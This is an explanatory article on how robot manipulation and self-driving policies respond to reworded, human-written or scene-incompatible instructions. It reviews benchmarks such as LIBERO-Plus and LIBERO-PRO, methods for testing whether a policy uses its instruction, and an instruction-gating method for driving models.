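It is hard to change the form of a sentence without changing anything else. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* gives five rewrites of an instruction to pick up a bowl and place it on a plate. The "lexical" rewrite replaces "pick up" with "retrieve" and "place" with "settle" but keeps the order. The "structural" rewrite turns the command into a statement: "there is a black bowl, and its new spot is on the plate". These two keep word choice and sentence form well separated. The rewrite meant to test typing errors contains "ramekn" but also begins "what i want is", so a failure could come from the misspelling or the changed form.

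Longer instructions can also differ in how much they tell the robot. In *Language-Conditioned World Modeling for Visual Navigation*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote a concise, a detailed and a landmark-based instruction for each of 39,016 recorded robot journeys. They conclude that the density of useful directions matters more than rich description. This can help people write instructions, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sentence form, because the three versions contain different information.

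Adding irrelevant words is a cleaner test. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) appended two random ordinary words to the instructions of eight robot policies. Success fell by 36 points for SmolVLA, a small policy, and by 69 points for a version of it with extra training. None of the other six changed by more than 4.5 points on average.

### From template sentences to human ones

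Instructions from real users are new to an agent in several ways at once. Hill and colleagues measured the combined effect in 2020 by training agents only on template instructions and testing them on sentences that people had typed. In one of two simulated-room tasks, the agent received "Find a" followed by one of 80 object names and had to lift the correct one of two objects. In the other, it had to put one of three movable objects on a bed or a tray.

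To collect instructions for the first task, the researchers showed 40 people an object and asked them to write down what they saw. For the second, people had to ask somebody to put a red object on a white one without mentioning the colours. The answers contained 557 different words in the first task and 180 in the second, compared with 82 and 19 in the templates. Some had typing errors ("Keep the cup in atub"), and some were wrong, such as "Find the cardboard" for a flag.

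The table gives success rates in per cent, each over 1,000 episodes. "Typos" means the training instructions contained random typing errors. Word pieces are fragments such as common syllables, so an encoder that uses them can still process a misspelt or unfamiliar word.

| Language encoder | Find: template | Find: synonym | Find: human | Put: template | Put: two synonyms | Put: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
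| Fixed random vectors, averaged | 86 | 49 | 48 | 99 | 15 | 39 |
| Transformer from scratch, whole words | 91 | 58 | 61 | 99 | 3 | 36 |
| Same, with typos | 86 | 62 | 70 | 97 | 17 | 45 |
| Transformer from scratch, word pieces | 89 | 57 | 66 | 98 | 10 | 42 |
| Same, with typos | 86 | 64 | 69 | 97 | 13 | 56 |
| Pretrained word vectors | 89 | 62 | 64 | 99 | 36 | 55 |
| BERT, averaged | 93 | 77 | 76 | 99 | 57 | 49 |
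| BERT with self-attention | 91 | 70 | 70 | 99 | 56 | 54 |
| BERT with image and word attention | 88 | 68 | 67 | 99 | 47 | 43 |
| Same, with typos | 89 | 74 | 73 | 98 | 70 | 70 |
| People following the instructions | – | – | 75 | – | – | 69 |
| Random choice | 50 | 50 | 50 | 17 | 17 | 17 |

Success on template instructions poorly predicted success on other instructions. On the putting task, every encoder reached at least 97% success with template instructions, but success with human instructions ranged from 36% to 70%.

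Knowing synonyms wasn't enough to handle human instructions either. With two synonyms, averaged BERT did far better than the word-piece transformer trained with typos, but it did worse on human instructions, at 49% against 56%. The putting instructions contained many spelling mistakes, so robustness to errors probably mattered about as much as knowledge of meaning, and the best agent had both.

It did about as well as people who were new to the game. That comparison is rough because five people played twenty episodes each, so the margin of error is at least nine points. People also failed when the instruction was ambiguous or named the wrong object, so a 100% success rate may not have been possible.

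In the putting task, an agent could succeed by recognising the two nouns and ignoring the verb, the preposition and the word order. Every instruction meant "on", even when someone wrote "in", and only the bed and the tray could be underneath. Recognising the nouns would not be enough for "put the red block on the green block", where either block could go on top. Hill and colleagues list new verbs as future work.

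### What a fixed vocabulary costs

A designer could avoid most of these tests by accepting only the sentences used in training. The most obvious drawback is that users can't state some goals. If the system accepts only six sentences about stacking, a user can't ask the arm to take the red block off again. Similarly, a user can't ask for "left of" if the hand-picked predicates don't include it.

A program with a fixed vocabulary may also have no code for a word such as "crimson", in which case it has to reject the sentence or guess. Word pieces give every word a code without giving it a meaning. Hill and colleagues' word-piece transformer had codes for both synonyms and still did worse than random choice.

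A designer can add new wordings to the list, but a one-hot code treats each as a new task. With three verbs and three words for each colour, the six stacking goals have 6 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 162 sentences. A thousand practice attempts, spread evenly, would give about 167 to each goal but only about six to each sentence.

### The case for it, and how well it holds up

Supporters of a fixed vocabulary can point out that a program can check every goal, the agent needs less practice, and each instruction has one meaning.

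A program can score an agent on new wordings as long as the set of goals is fixed, even if the vocabulary isn't. Hill and colleagues' program could score the agent on free human sentences because it knew which object each person had been looking at. Similarly, an engineer can collect 50 wordings of "put the red block on the green block" and use the same programmed check for all of them.

There is good evidence that a fixed vocabulary needs less practice when the list is short. *CoBoVLA* (Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal, 2026) cites a policy with only half a million parameters that replaces language with a lookup table of 40 task numbers. It succeeds 95.8% of the time on LIBERO, close to the best large models. The advantage disappears once goals are combined, as it did for the one-hot code in Chan and colleagues' comparison. Because the policy scores this well without processing language, a high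 score on standard LIBERO is not evidence that a policy understands language.

Free language has plenty of ambiguity, which a fixed code removes for the policy. Watts and Cui discarded 8 of the 23 significant results for π0.5 because a word such as "bottle" or "stand" could refer to more than one object in the scene. But the user still has to pick the right entry from a fixed list, and that entry can leave details open.

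These arguments support a fixed set of codes inside the system more than a fixed vocabulary for the user. Arora and colleagues built a policy that uses such codes. Its text encoder turns each step of an instruction into six codes from a learned list of 32, and the networks that plan and produce the movements receive only those codes. To teach the encoder new wordings, the researchers generated 27,222 paraphrases and needed no new robot recordings.

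The policy succeeded on 81.1% of LIBERO-Para's instructions. On matched episodes, it reached 78.5%, compared with 36.5% for SmolVLA fine-tuned on the same paraphrases. SmolVLA is unusually sensitive to wording, so the advantage over other policies may be smaller. The codes also make failures easier to locate. With the right codes, success was 91.0%, almost the same as with the original instructions. With wrong codes it was 27.2%. If $p$ is the share of instructions that got the right codes,

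$$0.811 = 0.910\,p + 0.272\,(1-p),$$

so $p$ is about 0.84. The encoder got roughly one paraphrase in six wrong, a better rate than the rough estimate for TALAR's translator on new wordings.

The codes can also be combined to a limited extent. Arora and colleagues tested the policy on sentences describing two tasks to do in a row, though they had recorded no two-task demonstrations. The policy completed both tasks in 48.8% of attempts.

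Watts and Cui kept language as the interface but rewrote each request in words that the policy handles well. A language model derived 10 to 20 rules from earlier successes and failures, such as never changing "plate" to "dish". On LIBERO tasks that π0.5 had trained on, its success rate rose from 93.6% to 97.8%. On twelve other tasks, with requests written by people aged 11 to 85, π0's success rate rose from 23% to about 28%.

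### What pretrained models have changed

With pretrained models, it matters much less whether every word appears in the robot's own training data. The clearest evidence comes from another of Watts and Cui's experiments with π0. With standard instructions, π0 did 21 points worse on tasks whose object names were missing from its robot training data. When they searched for the best wording of each task, the gap shrank to 3 points, which suggests that the policy could often do the task if given the right words.

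Current open models still differ widely in how well they follow paraphrased instructions. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports success rates from 51% to 82% on LIBERO-Para. The model that was most robust to visual changes ranked only fourth on paraphrases, so a general robustness score can hide a weakness in language.

Robot training data is now part of the limit. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit in which fewer than 2% of the instructions in robot training sets were linguistically unique. When the same few sentences recur thousands of times, a policy can do well by memorising them. For one model and one task, Kurihara and Sunamoto found that fine-tuning on varied landmark words also improved completion for synonyms absent from the fine-tuning data, while more training on the original instructions did not.

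Training on more paraphrases can't teach a robot a movement it has never made. A vision-language model may correctly interpret "to the left of", but an arm that has only stacked blocks still has to learn where to release them. Combining known movements can also be difficult. *LIBERO-PRO* describes a policy that could place a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when given both tasks in one sentence.

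### Does the policy use the sentence at all?

A policy that ignores its instructions will look perfectly robust to new wordings. There are three ways to find out.

The quickest way to test whether a policy uses its instruction is to remove the instruction or replace it with a generic one. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every LIBERO instruction with a generic command such as "do something". One version of π0 still succeeded 96.2% of the time on the Object suite, but only 5.4% of the time on the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share one scene. This matches Lian and colleagues' results with blank instructions, so high success without the original instruction may only mean that the policy could infer the task from the scene. A drop in success is also ambiguous, because the unfamiliar command itself could have disrupted the policy.

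Shuffling can mean two things. An engineer can scramble the words within a sentence to test whether their order matters. This is risky to score automatically, because scrambling "put the red block on the green block" can produce the reverse instruction. The other method gives each recorded scene an instruction $\ell'$ from a different scene and measures how much worse the model predicts the recorded action $a$:

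$$\Delta = L(a \mid s, \ell') - L(a \mid s, \ell).$$

If $\Delta$ is near zero, the instruction contributes little to predicting the action on that data. This requires no new robot attempts.

Swapping the instruction is the most informative test. The engineer runs the policy twice from the same starting scene, each time with a different instruction. Both instructions are possible, but they can't both be satisfied at once, such as "put the red block on the green block" and its reverse. The policy gets credit only if it carries out both in their separate runs. A policy that ignores the instruction could score 50% on the individual runs but would score zero on the pairs.

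### The LIBERO robustness tests

In 2025, two studies concluded that robot policies largely ignore language. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change, including new camera angles and rewritten instructions. Rewriting the instructions lowered success by 25 points on average, the second-smallest effect of the seven. With the instruction left blank, the OpenVLA-OFT policy did about as well as before on the Object suite and much worse only on a suite of longer tasks. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to go for the original object.

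*LIBERO-PRO* reports similar behaviour. When someone removed the bottle that a robot was supposed to pick up, the robot still reached for where it had been. Models that succeeded more than 90% of the time on standard LIBERO fell to zero in some tests with moved objects or altered tasks. The standard tests didn't reveal these failures because they use the same instructions, objects and goals as training, with only tiny changes in position.

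OpenVLA lost 50 points and π0 lost 33 when their instructions were reworded. A policy that ignored instructions completely would have lost nothing, so Fei and colleagues' claim that models tend to do this is too strong.

Ide and colleagues ran the swap test on newer and older policies, replacing the original instruction with one for another task in the Goal suite's shared scene. Every policy carried out the new task in 76% to 99% of attempts and never the original one.

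These results are compatible. Ide and colleagues' new instruction was always one that the policy had practised in that scene. The tomato sauce was in Fei and colleagues' scene, but apparently as something to leave alone. Policies can evidently use a sentence to choose between tasks they have practised in one scene, but may still fail when they have to use a familiar word to identify a different object in another scene.

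Ide and colleagues also found a fault in LIBERO-Plus. In 85% of its test cases, the software added settings to the end of the instruction, such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". Removing them raised success on the Object suite from 7% to 59% for the version of SmolVLA with extra training, and reversed its ranking against π0. Most other models changed little. The fault distorted tests that were supposed to change only the scene, but it doesn't explain the results for rewritten instructions, which Ide and colleagues left as they were. Arora and colleagues found that some copies of LIBERO reword five of the ten Goal instructions without notice. The rewording cut SmolVLA's successes on those tasks from 37 of 50 to 11. Anyone testing a policy should save the exact text it received.

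### Requests that the scene rules out

A policy can also follow instructions too readily. *Cartender* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) examined this in self-driving cars, where recordings show only one response to each situation. The paper first applied the removal, shuffling and swapping tests to three existing driving models. Each model used its own data or simulator, so the results aren't directly comparable.

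| Driving model | Change in path without the instruction | Rise in loss after shuffling | Both swapped requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Drive | 0.064 m | – | 21.1% |
| SimLingo | 2.511 m | 0.232 for route, 1.289 for speed | 50.0% |
| LMDrive | 0.178 m | 0.011 | 3.2% |

LMDrive's predicted paths were only 0.2 metres from the recorded ones on average, yet it almost never fulfilled both requests in a pair. SimLingo clearly used the instruction but failed at least one request in half of the pairs.

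To train a better policy, Chen and colleagues had a vision-language model propose other actions the car could have taken in each recorded scene, along with matching instructions. They also labelled some instructions as impossible in the scene. A network trained only to imitate the recordings fulfilled both requests in 23.7% of pairs. Imitating the extra examples as well raised this to 39.5%, and the full method reached 57.0%. The rest of the gain came from training with a reward for following instructions and from a gate that reduces the instruction's influence when the scene doesn't allow the request.

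The gate multiplies two estimates,

$$g = c_\ell \; p_s(k),$$

where $k$ is the manoeuvre requested, $c_\ell$ is the model's confidence that it has read the request correctly, and $p_s(k)$ is how likely the scene is to allow it. The model then predicts the car's path twice, with the instruction and without it, and mixes the two predictions:

$$v = v_{\text{without}} + g\,(v_{\text{with}} - v_{\text{without}}).$$

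If someone says "turn left" where there is no road to the left, the values might be 0.9 and 0.1. The instruction then has only 9% of its usual influence.

With the gate, the car carried out 14.18% of unsupported requests instead of 53.36%. But in a related test, it also carried out fewer supported requests, 43.8% instead of 61.6%. Chen and colleagues' average of the success rates on supported and unsupported requests rose from 54.1% without a gate to 64.8% with it, but a gate fixed at one value for every scene reached 61.9%. Almost three quarters of the improvement therefore came from weakening all instructions equally, and the rest came from judging which ones the scene allowed.

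The gate also doesn't make the system refuse. If an arm with a gate like this were told to put the red block on a yellow block that isn't there, it would act on the scene alone. It might stack the red block on a green one, and the user would have no way of knowing that it had disregarded the request.
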